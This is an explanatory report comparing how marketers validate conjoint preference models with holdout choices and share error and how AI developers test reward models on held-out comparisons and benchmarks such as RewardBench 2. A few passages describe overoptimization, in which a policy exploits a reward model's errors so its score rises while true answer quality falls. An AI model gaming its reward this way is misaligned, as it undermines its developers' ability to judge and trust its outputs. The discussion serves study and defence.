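# Validating preference models: holdout choices and market shares in marketing, held-out pairwise accuracy in AI

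## What are conjoint models and reward models used for?

Conjoint analysis is a survey method that infers how much people value each feature of a product from how they rate or choose between whole products. Marketers have relied on it since the 1970s to design products and set prices. A reward model is a newer tool from artificial intelligence that scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on people's comparisons between answers. The two methods were developed in separate professions, but both treat a choice between options as noisy information about how much the chooser values each one. With enough choices, a statistician can fit a model that predicts new choices.

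Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019), in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, cite an estimate of 18,000 conjoint studies a year and note that courts have awarded billion-dollar judgments for patent or copyright infringement based on such studies. Reward models are used less visibly, to train AI systems. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit the training method built around them with a central role in landmark systems such as InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

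### From choices to partworths

Over 80% of conjoint studies are now choice-based, meaning respondents repeatedly pick one product from a small set. Hauser and colleagues ran such a study on smartwatches that differed in case colour (silver or gold), face (round or rectangular), band (black leather, brown leather or matching metal) and price ($299, $349, $399 or $449). Each respondent saw 16 sets of three watches, picked a favourite from each and then indicated whether they would buy it.

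Older conjoint surveys had people rate products one at a time. Eggers, Sattler and colleagues (2022) explain in *Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that choices replaced ratings because shoppers choose products rather than score them from 0 to 10, and because it is often unclear how a rating would translate into a purchase. However, a single choice carries less information than a set of ratings, so respondents have to make many choices, and they get tired. In a review of 42 journal articles, 27 had used 15 choice sets or fewer.

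The analyst uses the choices to estimate partworths, the values a person places on each level of each product feature. In the usual model, a product's utility is the sum of its partworths. For example, an invented respondent values a silver case 0.4 more than a gold one, a rectangular face 0.8 more than a round one, and a black leather band 0.3 more than a metal one, while every $50 above $299 lowers utility by 0.5. Three watches then compare as follows.

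| Watch | Case | Face | Band | Price | Utility | Predicted probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silver | Rectangular | Black leather | $399 | 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 0.5 | 42% |
| B | Gold | Round | Black leather | $299 | 0.3 | 35% |
| C | Silver | Round | Metal | $349 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 23% |

The last column needs a further assumption. People don't always pick the option with the highest utility as the analyst computes it. They get distracted, or they care about something the survey left out. Random utility theory handles this by adding a random error to each option's utility and supposing that the person picks whichever total comes out highest. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option $i$ takes a compact form, the logit formula:

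$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

Here $V_i$ is the utility of option $i$, and the sum runs over every option in the set. For watch A, the formula gives 1.65 / (1.65 + 1.35 + 0.90), or 42%.

Partworths also convert into money. This respondent loses 0.5 of utility for each extra $50, so a rectangular face is worth $80 to them. Doubling every partworth would leave that $80 and the ranking of the watches unchanged, but it would push the choice probabilities further from chance. The overall size of the partworths is called their scale, and it can change which price or design looks best.

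### What a firm does with the partworths

To make decisions from partworths, firms usually feed them into a market simulator, a program that takes a list of competing products and returns the share of respondents expected to choose each one. Sawtooth Software's *CBC market simulator*, a help page from a leading maker of conjoint software, likens the program to a "voting machine". In the simplest version, the simulator adds up each respondent's partworths for each product, gives that person's vote to the product with the highest total, and counts the votes. Other versions split each vote among the products according to their logit probabilities.

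*Market Simulators for Conjoint Analysis* (Orme, 2019) works through a made-up market with two products, Mellow at $100 and Mild at $200, which take 64.3% and 35.7% of the simulated vote. A third firm wants to enter with a product called Middling. At $150, it would take 36.2%, mostly from Mellow. The analyst then varies Middling's price to trace out a demand curve. Its share rises to 50.5% at $100, falls to 23.9% at $200, and equals Mellow's at $136. The same procedure works for a whole product line, where the firm also wants to know how many customers a new model would take from its older ones.

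Orme acknowledges that simulated shares need not match real market shares, which also depend on distribution, advertising and the sales force, none of which a conjoint survey captures. A firm that maximizes share alone will often get a trivial recommendation, the best features at the lowest price, so a sensible search has to include costs.

Choosing which smartwatch to launch is a search over possible designs. The features allow 48 different watches, or 1,128 different pairs if the firm launches two. A computer can score every option, and the firm will launch the watch or pair with the highest score.

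### From comparisons to reward scores

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers to a prompt and draws one. Developers who want to improve the model call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule that picks actions. They have people write some ideal answers for it to imitate. But good tone or tact is hard to pin down in a single correct answer, and Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one.

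The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since office-holders change. The person's preference for the second answer is one data point.

To build a reward model, developers often take an existing language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between them into the probability that a person prefers answer 1:

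$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the answer the person preferred. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the predicted probability is 88% and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the penalty is 2.13. Reducing these penalties over many pairs brings the order of the scores into line with people's choices.

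This is the conjoint formula again. Take the logit formula with two options and divide top and bottom by $e^{V_1}$:

$$\frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1} + e^{V_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_1 - V_2)}} = \sigma(V_1 - V_2)$$

If watch C is unavailable, the respondent above picks watch A over watch B with probability $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. A reward model that scores two answers 0.5 and 0.3 would likewise give the first a 55% chance of being preferred. Economists have noticed the similarity. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the reward model's formula a binary logit and traces it to the economist Daniel McFadden. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) credits McFadden with formalizing random utility models in 1974. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, describe marketing, transport planning and language-model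 training as uses of the same family of models.

Neither conjoint models nor reward models can determine absolute utility, because choices show only differences in utility. Adding 10 to every score changes none of a model's predictions, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer.

Conjoint models and reward models differ in what goes into the utility. The conjoint analyst picks the features in advance, and the smartwatch study needed only four feature contrasts and a price coefficient for each person. A reward model instead uses the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer, which for LLaMA 7B, a small model by current standards, is 4,096 numbers. Liu and colleagues show that if those numbers stay fixed, fitting the final layer is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' numbers. In practice developers train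 the whole network, so the features change too. Nobody can read a partworth for politeness off the trained network or list all the possible answers the way an analyst can list 48 watches.

### What a developer does with the scores

Since no one can score every answer, developers score a sample. In the simplest method, best-of-n, they draw $n$ answers from the language model, score them all, and keep the highest-scoring one, without changing the model itself.

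The reward model can instead be used to change the policy through reinforcement learning. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Repeating this many times builds the reward model's judgments into the policy, so it no longer needs to draw a batch of answers for each question. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats this as an economic trade-off because preferences built in during training are harder to revise than those applied afterwards, which matters if the objective may change.

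Left to itself, such training can go wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard reason: a policy trained on the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how much more probable the new policy makes its own answers than the starting model did, on average and on a logarithmic scale. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

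The exact solution to this problem is a policy that multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 2 points higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up about 7 times as likely as the other when $\beta$ is 1. Halving $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so the policy follows the scores more closely and the ratio rises to about 55.

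Best-of-n has a similar built-in limit. Picking the best of $n$ samples moves the output at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the starting model in KL divergence, according to *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares the two methods for image generators. This bound is about 1.8 for 16 samples and only 5.9 for 1,000.

Current practice reflects the worry about exploitation. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training a language model, puts reinforcement learning on a reward model last, to shorten the time spent training against a score that can be gamed. It uses an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and a team that uses a reward model built by others needs a way to tell whether it is any good.

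### What a validation can establish

Developers can test a reward model separately before they train anything on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) counts this among the reward model's practical benefits. Companies can likewise test a conjoint model before they launch a product. But calling either model "good" can mean several things.

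Validating a preference model can mean testing whether it predicts further answers of the same kind. Sawtooth Software's *Glossary of Terms* describes a respondent who completes eighteen choice tasks and then one more, a holdout task, which the analyst leaves out of the estimation and tries to predict. The hit rate is the share of holdout tasks in which the respondent chose the option with the highest predicted utility. Reward models have a similar measure, pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Both tests are easy to run because the held-out answers are collected along with the rest.

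Validating a preference model can also mean testing whether it predicts behaviour in other settings, which marketers call external validity. Hauser and colleagues write that the ideal test would be to put the hypothetical watches on sale, but most such products never reach a shop, so the researchers imitated one. Three weeks after the survey, respondents saw all 12 combinations of case, face and band at once, at varying prices, and could choose one or none. The equivalent for a reward model is to test whether it agrees with other people's judgments, with judgments on other kinds of prompt, or with what users do when they aren't labelling data.

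The firm and the developer ultimately care about whether acting on the model gives good results. For the firm, the result is the profit from the watch it launches at the price it sets. For the developer, it is the quality of the answers produced by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, judged by whatever standard really counts. Researchers call that standard the ground-truth reward, and Rawat notes that it is unobserved; the reward model only approximates people's preferences. Regret is the gap, under the true standard, between the result obtained and the best result obtainable.

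A model can predict well and still produce a large regret. A hit rate is an average over questions written before the model existed, most of which involve unremarkable options, while a decision depends on the single option with the top score. If the model badly overrates one watch in 48, the hit rate may barely change, but the firm will build that watch. Best-of-n repeats this selection for every prompt, and reinforcement learning can push it until the true outcome gets worse while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. The rest of this report is about the gap between predicting held-out answers and getting good results from the options a model ranks first.

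## How do marketers test a conjoint model on holdout choices?

A holdout task looks like any other survey question to respondents. In the ordinary tasks of a choice-based conjoint study, the software shows different respondents different products, so that every feature level appears in many combinations. A holdout task is usually fixed, so everyone sees the same products. The analyst estimates partworths from the varying tasks, enters the holdout products into the market simulator and compares its predictions with what people chose.

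Because the products are fixed, the analyst can also compare predicted shares with observed ones. If 600 people choose among the same three watches, each watch's observed share is the fraction of people who chose it. In *validateHOT*, Schramm and Lichters (2025) describe fixed tasks as the typical way of checking a conjoint model. Their free software reports the hit rate, the share error, and measures such as the mean hit probability, which is the average probability the model gave to the options people chose.

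A poor match can have causes other than a poor model. *Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies* (Orme, 2015) lists mistakes in collecting or coding the data, mistakes in running the simulator, and respondents who answered inconsistently. Much of the everyday value of holdout tasks comes from catching such problems before a client sees the results.

### Writing tasks that can tell models apart

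A holdout question is useless as a test if everyone agrees that one watch is best, because almost any model will predict the choice. It is also useless if the watches are equally attractive, because a simulator that guesses at random will get the shares right. Orme therefore suggests aiming for shares of roughly 50/30/20 in a three-product task, which requires the analyst to have some idea of people's preferences in advance.

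A task can also be too easy for a particular person. Suppose a respondent will only wear a black leather band, and every task contains exactly one watch with that band. The respondent always picks that watch and the model always predicts it, but the answers don't show how this person values faces or prices. The model would be little help in predicting which watch the person would choose in a shop with five black-leather watches. Orme recommends holdout tasks in which several products share a level, especially on features that people use to rule products out.

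The position of the holdout tasks matters because people's answers change as they go through a survey. Their first answers are the noisiest. They give more weight to brand early and to price later, and they become more likely to choose "none of these". Orme suggests spreading the holdout tasks out, for instance as the 4th, 8th and 12th tasks in a 16-task survey. If they all came at the end, the analyst would be testing a model based on answers from the whole survey against the answers that price influences most.

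Dick Wittink, a marketing professor at Yale, argued in conference proceedings published by Sawtooth Software (2000) that if the holdout tasks resemble the estimation tasks too closely, the test measures little more than whether people answer the same kind of question the same way twice. He suggested changing the presentation, for example by listing the features in a different order. Even then, a good score on questions asked minutes later doesn't guarantee a good forecast of real sales.

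One reason to write separate holdout questions, even when the survey already contains plenty of questions, is that many surveys pick their estimation questions adaptively, using a respondent's earlier answers to choose the next products. These surveys often aim for utility balance, which means offering options that are about equally attractive to that person. Such questions can make estimation more efficient. Wittink cites a study in which five customized choice sets gave the same hit rate as nine standard ones.

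Adaptive questions make a poor test set because they tend to offer options that are close in utility. If the true utility difference between two watches is 0.1, the logit formula gives the better one a 52.5% chance of being chosen, so even a perfect model would be right only about half the time. With a difference of 2, it would be right 88% of the time. Adaptive questions also differ between respondents, so there may be no common set of products whose shares the analyst can count. Finally, they put the model used to choose them at a disadvantage. If the software chose a question because model X rated the options as nearly equal, model X has almost no basis for a prediction, while a rival model may predict a clear favourite.

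### Hit rate and share error

Suppose the survey has produced $M$ holdout answers. Write $c_m$ for the option chosen in answer $m$, and $\hat{c}_m$ for the option to which the model gives the highest utility for that respondent. Then

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{c}_m = c_m]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses at random among $J$ options will be right $1/J$ of the time, which is 50% for pairs and 33% for triples.

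Random guessing is a very weak baseline, though. If three products have choice shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, a model that always predicts the most popular one scores 50% without using any information about individuals. A hit rate of 55% on that task is 22 points above chance but only 5 points above that model.

Share error ignores who chose what and compares totals. For a task with $J$ options, with $S_j$ the observed share of option $j$ and $\hat{S}_j$ the predicted share, both in per cent,

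$$\text{share error} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \left| S_j - \hat{S}_j \right|$$

When a study has several holdout tasks, the analyst averages the results across them. Share error has a chance level too. If the actual shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, a simulator that gives each product a third of the market misses by 16.7, 3.3 and 13.3 points, so its share error is the average, 11.1 points.

The same model can score very differently on the two measures. Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 choose product A and 40 choose product B. A pooled model uses one set of partworths for everyone. If those partworths slightly favour A, the model predicts A for all 100 people and is right about 60 of them, so its hit rate is 60%.

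The model's share error depends on how the simulator converts utilities into shares. Under the first-choice rule, which assigns every choice to the option with the highest utility, the model predicts shares of 100/0, and the share error is 40 points. Under the logit rule, with a utility difference of 0.405 between A and B, the probability of choosing A is $\sigma(0.405) = 0.6$. The predicted shares are therefore 60/40, and the share error is zero. The partworths and the hit rate are the same under both rules.

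If every partworth doubled, the difference would become 0.81 and the logit shares would move to 69/31. The hit rate would stay at 60%, but the share error would rise to 9 points. Holdout tasks are therefore useful for checking scale. Sawtooth Software's *Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Analysis Studies* recommends lowering the scale when the simulator overpredicts the most popular products and raising it when the predictions are too flat. An analyst who adjusts the scale this way has fitted it to the holdout answers and needs new holdout tasks to measure share error independently.

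A model can also have a share error of zero and be wrong about every person. In a market of 100 people who care only about the colour of a watch, for example, fifty might always choose silver and the other fifty gold. If the holdout task offers a silver watch with a round face and a gold watch with a rectangular face at the same price, the observed shares will be 50/50.

Now suppose a faulty model assigns no value to colour. It estimates that the silver-lovers prefer rectangular faces and the gold-lovers prefer round ones, so it predicts that every silver-lover will buy the gold watch and every gold-lover the silver one. Its hit rate is 0%, but its predicted shares are 50/50 and its share error is zero.

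These errors can matter even to a firm that cares only about totals, because they don't always cancel. Suppose both watches have round faces, and the silver one costs $349 and the gold one $399. People with strong feelings about colour still split 50/50. The model includes a preference for low prices but none for colour, so it predicts that everyone will buy the silver watch, and the share error is 50 points. A second holdout task would have exposed the problem.

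### How many tasks, and whose answers

The suggested default in Sawtooth's survey software is two holdout tasks. Orme acknowledges that the company chose this number to encourage researchers to include any at all, and that two are probably enough only to reveal a major error. An analyst needs more to tell which of two models is better.

In *How Many Holdout Tasks for Model Validation?*, Chrzan (2015) used a simulation to answer the title's question. Chrzan created artificial respondents from the partworths of 620 real respondents to a study of tablet computers, and added a realistic amount of random error to their choices. Chrzan also gave them an extra liking for the largest memory and an interaction, meaning that the value of one feature depended on the level of another. Half the artificial respondents answered 10 estimation tasks and 20 holdout tasks, while the other half answered only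 the holdout tasks.

Chrzan fitted a correct model, which allowed for both complications, and another that left them out, then drew repeated samples from the 20 holdout tasks to see how often the correct model had the higher hit rate. The results below are for respondents whose other answers were used to estimate the models.

| Size of the added effects | 2 holdout tasks | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
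|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (1 point of utility) | 50% | 57% | 62% | 68% |
| Medium (2 points) | 76% | 87% | 96% | 97% |
| Large (3 points) | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

A higher hit rate is weaker evidence than a statistically significant difference. With medium effects and five tasks, the correct model had a significantly higher hit rate only 31% of the time. Orme cites Chrzan's work in advising that about five tasks are often enough when models differ moderately or greatly, and that small differences may need 15 or more. Chrzan was less optimistic about small effects, concluding that no practical number of tasks could reliably detect them.

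Chrzan regards this as tolerable because the small effects barely changed the accuracy of the simulations. But in the original data, moving from 64 to 128 gigabytes of memory was worth 0.91 points of utility on average, and the "small" effect added one point, more than doubling the value of the upgrade. A firm deciding whether to sell a 128-gigabyte model would want to know about it, and Chrzan acknowledges that effects smaller than the medium and large ones may well matter to managers.

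Marketers can hold out tasks or respondents. Holdout tasks usually go to the same respondents who answered the estimation tasks, so they test whether the model can predict new choices by people it already has data on. Holdout respondents are people whose answers marketers left out of the estimation, so they test whether the results carry over to the other people a firm hopes to sell to.

Predicting holdout respondents' choices is harder. *What are holdout choice sets and holdout respondents?*, a guide from Conjointly, another maker of conjoint software, explains that these people have no individual partworths, so the company's program predicts their choices from the population average. Everyone therefore gets the same prediction for a given task, and in the 60/40 example the hit rate could not exceed 60% however good the survey was. Conjointly tells users that lower scores are common with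 holdout respondents and don't necessarily indicate a problem, particularly when tastes vary.

Holdout respondents are also expensive, because a second sample can double the cost of a study. Orme suggests a compromise for 600 respondents who each answer 12 tasks, nine for estimation and three as holdouts. The analyst divides the sample into four groups of 150 and gives each group a different three holdouts, which yields 12 holdout tasks without lengthening anyone's survey. For a stricter test, the analyst can estimate the model from 450 people, predict the choices of the other 150, and repeat this for each group. Afterwards, the holdout answers can go back into the data for the final estimates. Orme is cautious about this last step, because a fixed task seen by everyone could introduce its own peculiarities.

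The share error is less precise when the group is small. If 60% of the population would choose A, the share in a random group of 150 will differ from 60% by about 3 points on average. Even a perfect model of the population would usually show a share error of that size.

### The ceiling set by inconsistent respondents

Hit rates have a ceiling below 100% because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. If someone chooses the better of two options 90% of the time, a model that captures their preferences perfectly will always predict the better option and will be right 90% of the time. No model can do better in the long run, because the person's mistakes can't be predicted from their preferences.

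An analyst can't observe the 90% directly but can ask the same question twice. The person gives matching answers by choosing the better option both times or the worse option both times:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

So this respondent repeats a choice 82% of the time. For a choice between two options the analyst can also work backwards. If $r$ is the rate at which someone repeats a choice, the highest possible hit rate for that person is

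$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2r - 1}}{2}$$

A repeat rate of 82% gives a ceiling of 90%, and a repeat rate of 70% gives about 82%.

When a survey has several holdout tasks, Orme advises repeating at least one to check how consistently respondents answer. If respondents agree with their own earlier answers only 50% of the time, Orme argues, a model that predicts only 50% of holdout choices may be doing about as well as it could, even though it looks like a failure.

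With two options, a 50% repeat rate means that people are choosing at random, so a model that scores 50% is doing as well as it can. With more options, a model that only matches the repeat rate can still have plenty of room to improve. Suppose a task has four products, and a respondent picks the favourite 68% of the time and spreads the remaining choices evenly over the other three. This person also repeats a choice about 50% of the time, but a perfect model would score 68% by always predicting the favourite. The best possible score is never lower than the repeat rate, and it is often higher.

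The formula assumes that everyone is equally consistent, so it can overstate the ceiling when applied to a whole-sample average. If half the respondents are perfectly consistent and half choose at random, the repeat rate for two-option tasks is 75%, and so is the ceiling, but the formula would give 85%.

Repeated tasks can also overstate reliability if people answer them mechanically. Someone who always clicks the left-hand product will look perfectly reliable, so Orme recommends changing the order of the products the second time. Analysts also use the repeats to find and remove inconsistent respondents. The hit rate among those who remain will usually be higher, but so will the highest hit rate a model could achieve, and the model itself may be no better.

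Inconsistent answers are a substantial problem in conjoint data. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent conjoint studies in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. Their results closely matched the published ones, but much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random noise. In lecture slides on the same project, King (2025) reports evidence from more than 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents and 137,785 answers. King advises anyone planning a survey to add one question to measure this inconsistency, much as Orme advises repeating a holdout task.

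### When hit rate and share error pick different winners

Most academic work on holdout tasks compares methods, and the choice of measure can decide which method scores best. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice*, Huber and colleagues (1993) used a large national study in the United States to compare several ways of finding out what people value. They asked people directly how much each feature matters, had them compare pairs of products, and had them judge full profiles, which describe products on every feature at once. They scored each method by its individual hit rate and by a measure that was new at the time, the mean absolute error of the shares predicted by a logit simulator.

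Combinations of methods consistently predicted choices better than single methods. Adaptive conjoint analysis, which combines direct ratings with paired comparisons, was more accurate than full profiles when respondents had no warm-up. Adding the direct ratings to the full-profile data removed the difference, and the most accurate predictions used direct ratings, paired comparisons and full profiles together. Full-profile answers were also significantly more accurate when they came after other tasks, which suggests that practice helps.

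According to Wittink, however, Huber and colleagues chose the best combination's weights to predict the holdout choices as well as possible, so those choices were no longer a clean test of it. But Wittink adds that equal weights, which need no tuning, would also have beaten each method used alone, so the case for combining methods doesn't depend on the tuning.

In that study, both measures favoured the combined methods. Hagerty (1986), in *The Cost of Simplifying Preference Models*, had already shown why the two measures may disagree. Hagerty derived formulas that predict, from a conjoint model's complexity, how accurately it will predict preferences in a validation sample. A simpler model often predicts individuals' preferences better, even when the more complicated model is true, but the true model is much more likely to predict market share better. The formulas correctly predicted the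 results of four earlier empirical papers and of simulations.

An invented example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose a simple model leaves out an interaction and so overestimates every respondent's utility for a certain watch by 1 point. A complex model includes the interaction and avoids this bias, but its estimates are noisier because it has more partworths to estimate from the same few answers. Let the variance of the random error in each person's predicted utility be 1 for the simple model and 3 for the complex one.

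| | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 1 | 0 |
| Random variance for one person | 1 | 3 |
| Expected squared error for one person | 2 | 3 |
| Random variance of the average over 100 people | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Expected squared error of that average | 1.01 | 0.03 |

For one person, the simple model is closer to the truth. Over 100 people, the random errors largely cancel if they are independent, but the bias remains in full because it is the same for everyone. In a real simulator the errors cancel less neatly, because shares are not simple averages of utility, but the effect is in the same direction. Wittink reports that Hagerty found this in several conjoint applications, where adding interactions improved predictions of shares and worsened predictions of individual choices.

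A more complex model can also raise the hit rate. In another study that Wittink describes, giving each respondent separate partworths produced more hits than using one set for everybody. People's tastes differed enough that the gain from modeling them separately outweighed the extra noise.

Common-sense corrections to the partworths can also improve one of the two measures while worsening the other. Analysts often require every respondent's partworths to follow an obvious order, such as a higher partworth for a low price than for a high one. In Sawtooth's review of earlier studies, such constraints raised the hit rate of full-profile conjoint by an average of 9 percentage points. But in a 1999 study with six holdout tasks of three options each, the constraints raised the hit rate and also increased the share error.

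Wittink explains this with a product that comes in red or green. Suppose nobody cares about the colour, but random error makes half the respondents appear to prefer green by 0.4 and the other half red by 0.4. The average preference is correctly zero. An analyst who is convinced that nobody could prefer red sets the second group's preference to zero. This corrects the estimate for each respondent in that group, but the average now favours green by 0.2 because the first group's errors are no longer offset.

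Tailoring questions to each respondent has had a similar effect. At the same conference, Sue York and Geoff Hall compared a standard survey with one that showed people only the brands and package types they were likely to consider. The tailored survey had a higher hit rate but predicted shares less accurately.

Wittink resolves such conflicts by choosing the measure that suits the decision. A manufacturer with a handful of business customers needs to know which of them will buy, so it should use the hit rate. A firm selling watches to the public needs to know how many it will sell, so it can accept a model that is often wrong about individuals if the errors cancel across the products it might launch.

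## How is a reward model tested on held-out comparisons?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the counterpart of a conjoint model's hit rate. Write $r(x_i, y_i^+)$ for the score of the preferred answer to prompt $x_i$ and $r(x_i, y_i^-)$ for the score of the other one. Over $N$ held-out comparisons,

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

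Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the example about South Africa's president, the comparison counts as correct if the model scores the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa above "Jacob Zuma", whether the margin is 0.01 or 10.

The formula is simple, but the result depends heavily on how the test set's creators choose the prompts, obtain the answers, and decide which answer in each pair is better.

### From a random split to public benchmarks

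The easiest test set to make is a random sample of the comparisons collected for training. A developer might train on 90% of them and test on the rest. But this split can leak training data into the test set. If annotators compared several answers to the question about the president, the same answer may appear in both sets. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about where to place advertisements in chatbot answers, prevents this by keeping all comparisons from one conversation on the same side of the split.

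Even a clean split only shows how the model does on new questions from the same source, labeled by the same kind of annotators. It also can't be used to compare two reward models whose developers used different data.

Testing on outside data solves that problem, but the two kinds of score are hard to compare. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge answers, partly on a dataset of human preferences called HelpSteer3. The trained model scored 77% on HelpSteer3's own test pairs and 65% on RewardBench 2, an outside benchmark. Most of this gap seems to come from RewardBench 2 being harder rather than from a failure to generalize. Before the training, the same model scored 72% on HelpSteer3 and 52% on RewardBench 2, so it improved more on the outside test.

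The Allen Institute for AI released *RewardBench*, the first public benchmark for reward models, in March 2024. It contains about 3,000 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. In many pairs, the rejected answer has a subtle but verifiable flaw, such as a bug or a wrong fact.

RewardBench became outdated quickly. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) described scores on it as close to saturation and noted that its design favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Its prompts had also appeared in training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the makers of the widely used Skywork preference dataset removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench.

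### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, replaced the old benchmark with newer prompts and a harder format. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to score the good answer above all three:

$$\text{best-of-4 accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{k=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_{ik}^-)\right]$$

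The product is 1 only if the model gets all three comparisons right. Random guessing now gives 25%. The last column below shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the original paper.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer good | What decides the label | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Two language models, which must agree | 84.6% |
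| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, plus a manual check | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | Correct solution | A majority vote, plus a manual check | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as appropriate | Written criteria, plus a manual check | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Stays on topic | The method: bad answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4% |
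| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | A manual check | 81.2% |

None of these labels is based on people's preferences. Malik and colleagues wanted answers that were right or wrong, because preferences are subjective. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can recognize good answers by the benchmark's criteria, but it is only indirect evidence that the model predicts what people would choose.

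The Ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one and give the correct answers similar scores. Suppose it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0. Green beats brown by 1.6, while red and green differ by only 0.4, so the model does well on both counts. If green scored 1.2, the order would still be right, but the gap between red and green would be 1.8, far larger than the 0.2 between green and brown. A policy trained on those scores would learn to say "red" every time.

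The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. Skywork's model averaged 84.1%. Models that led the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the new one, though some of that drop comes from requiring the good answer to outscore three bad answers instead of one.

In June 2026, Skywork's 84.1% was still the highest score among the conventional reward models that *Skill-RM* (2026) compared. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, part of a database of test results, covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not saturated. Li and colleagues were still using the benchmark in October.

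Most newer benchmarks with similar names are narrower in scope. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one for long documents and another for individual users' criteria. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to mixtures of text and images, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026) covers long research reports.

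Two scores labelled "RewardBench 2" may not be comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset and sets aside 500 other prompts to develop its method, which leaves 1,263 for testing. Leaving out only Ties can change a ranking. In the original results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5% and the smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 78.4%. Without Ties, the Skywork model would lead by 79.5% to 79.2%.

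### One model, many scores

The Rufus-Air recipe uses the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy ranges from 49% to 92% depending on the test.

Much of this variation comes from how hard the pairs are. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can spot a small, deliberately inserted error and ignore polished presentation. The correct answer is the more polished one in the easy pairs and the less polished one in the hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects scores that show the difference between the two.

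| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 67.6% |

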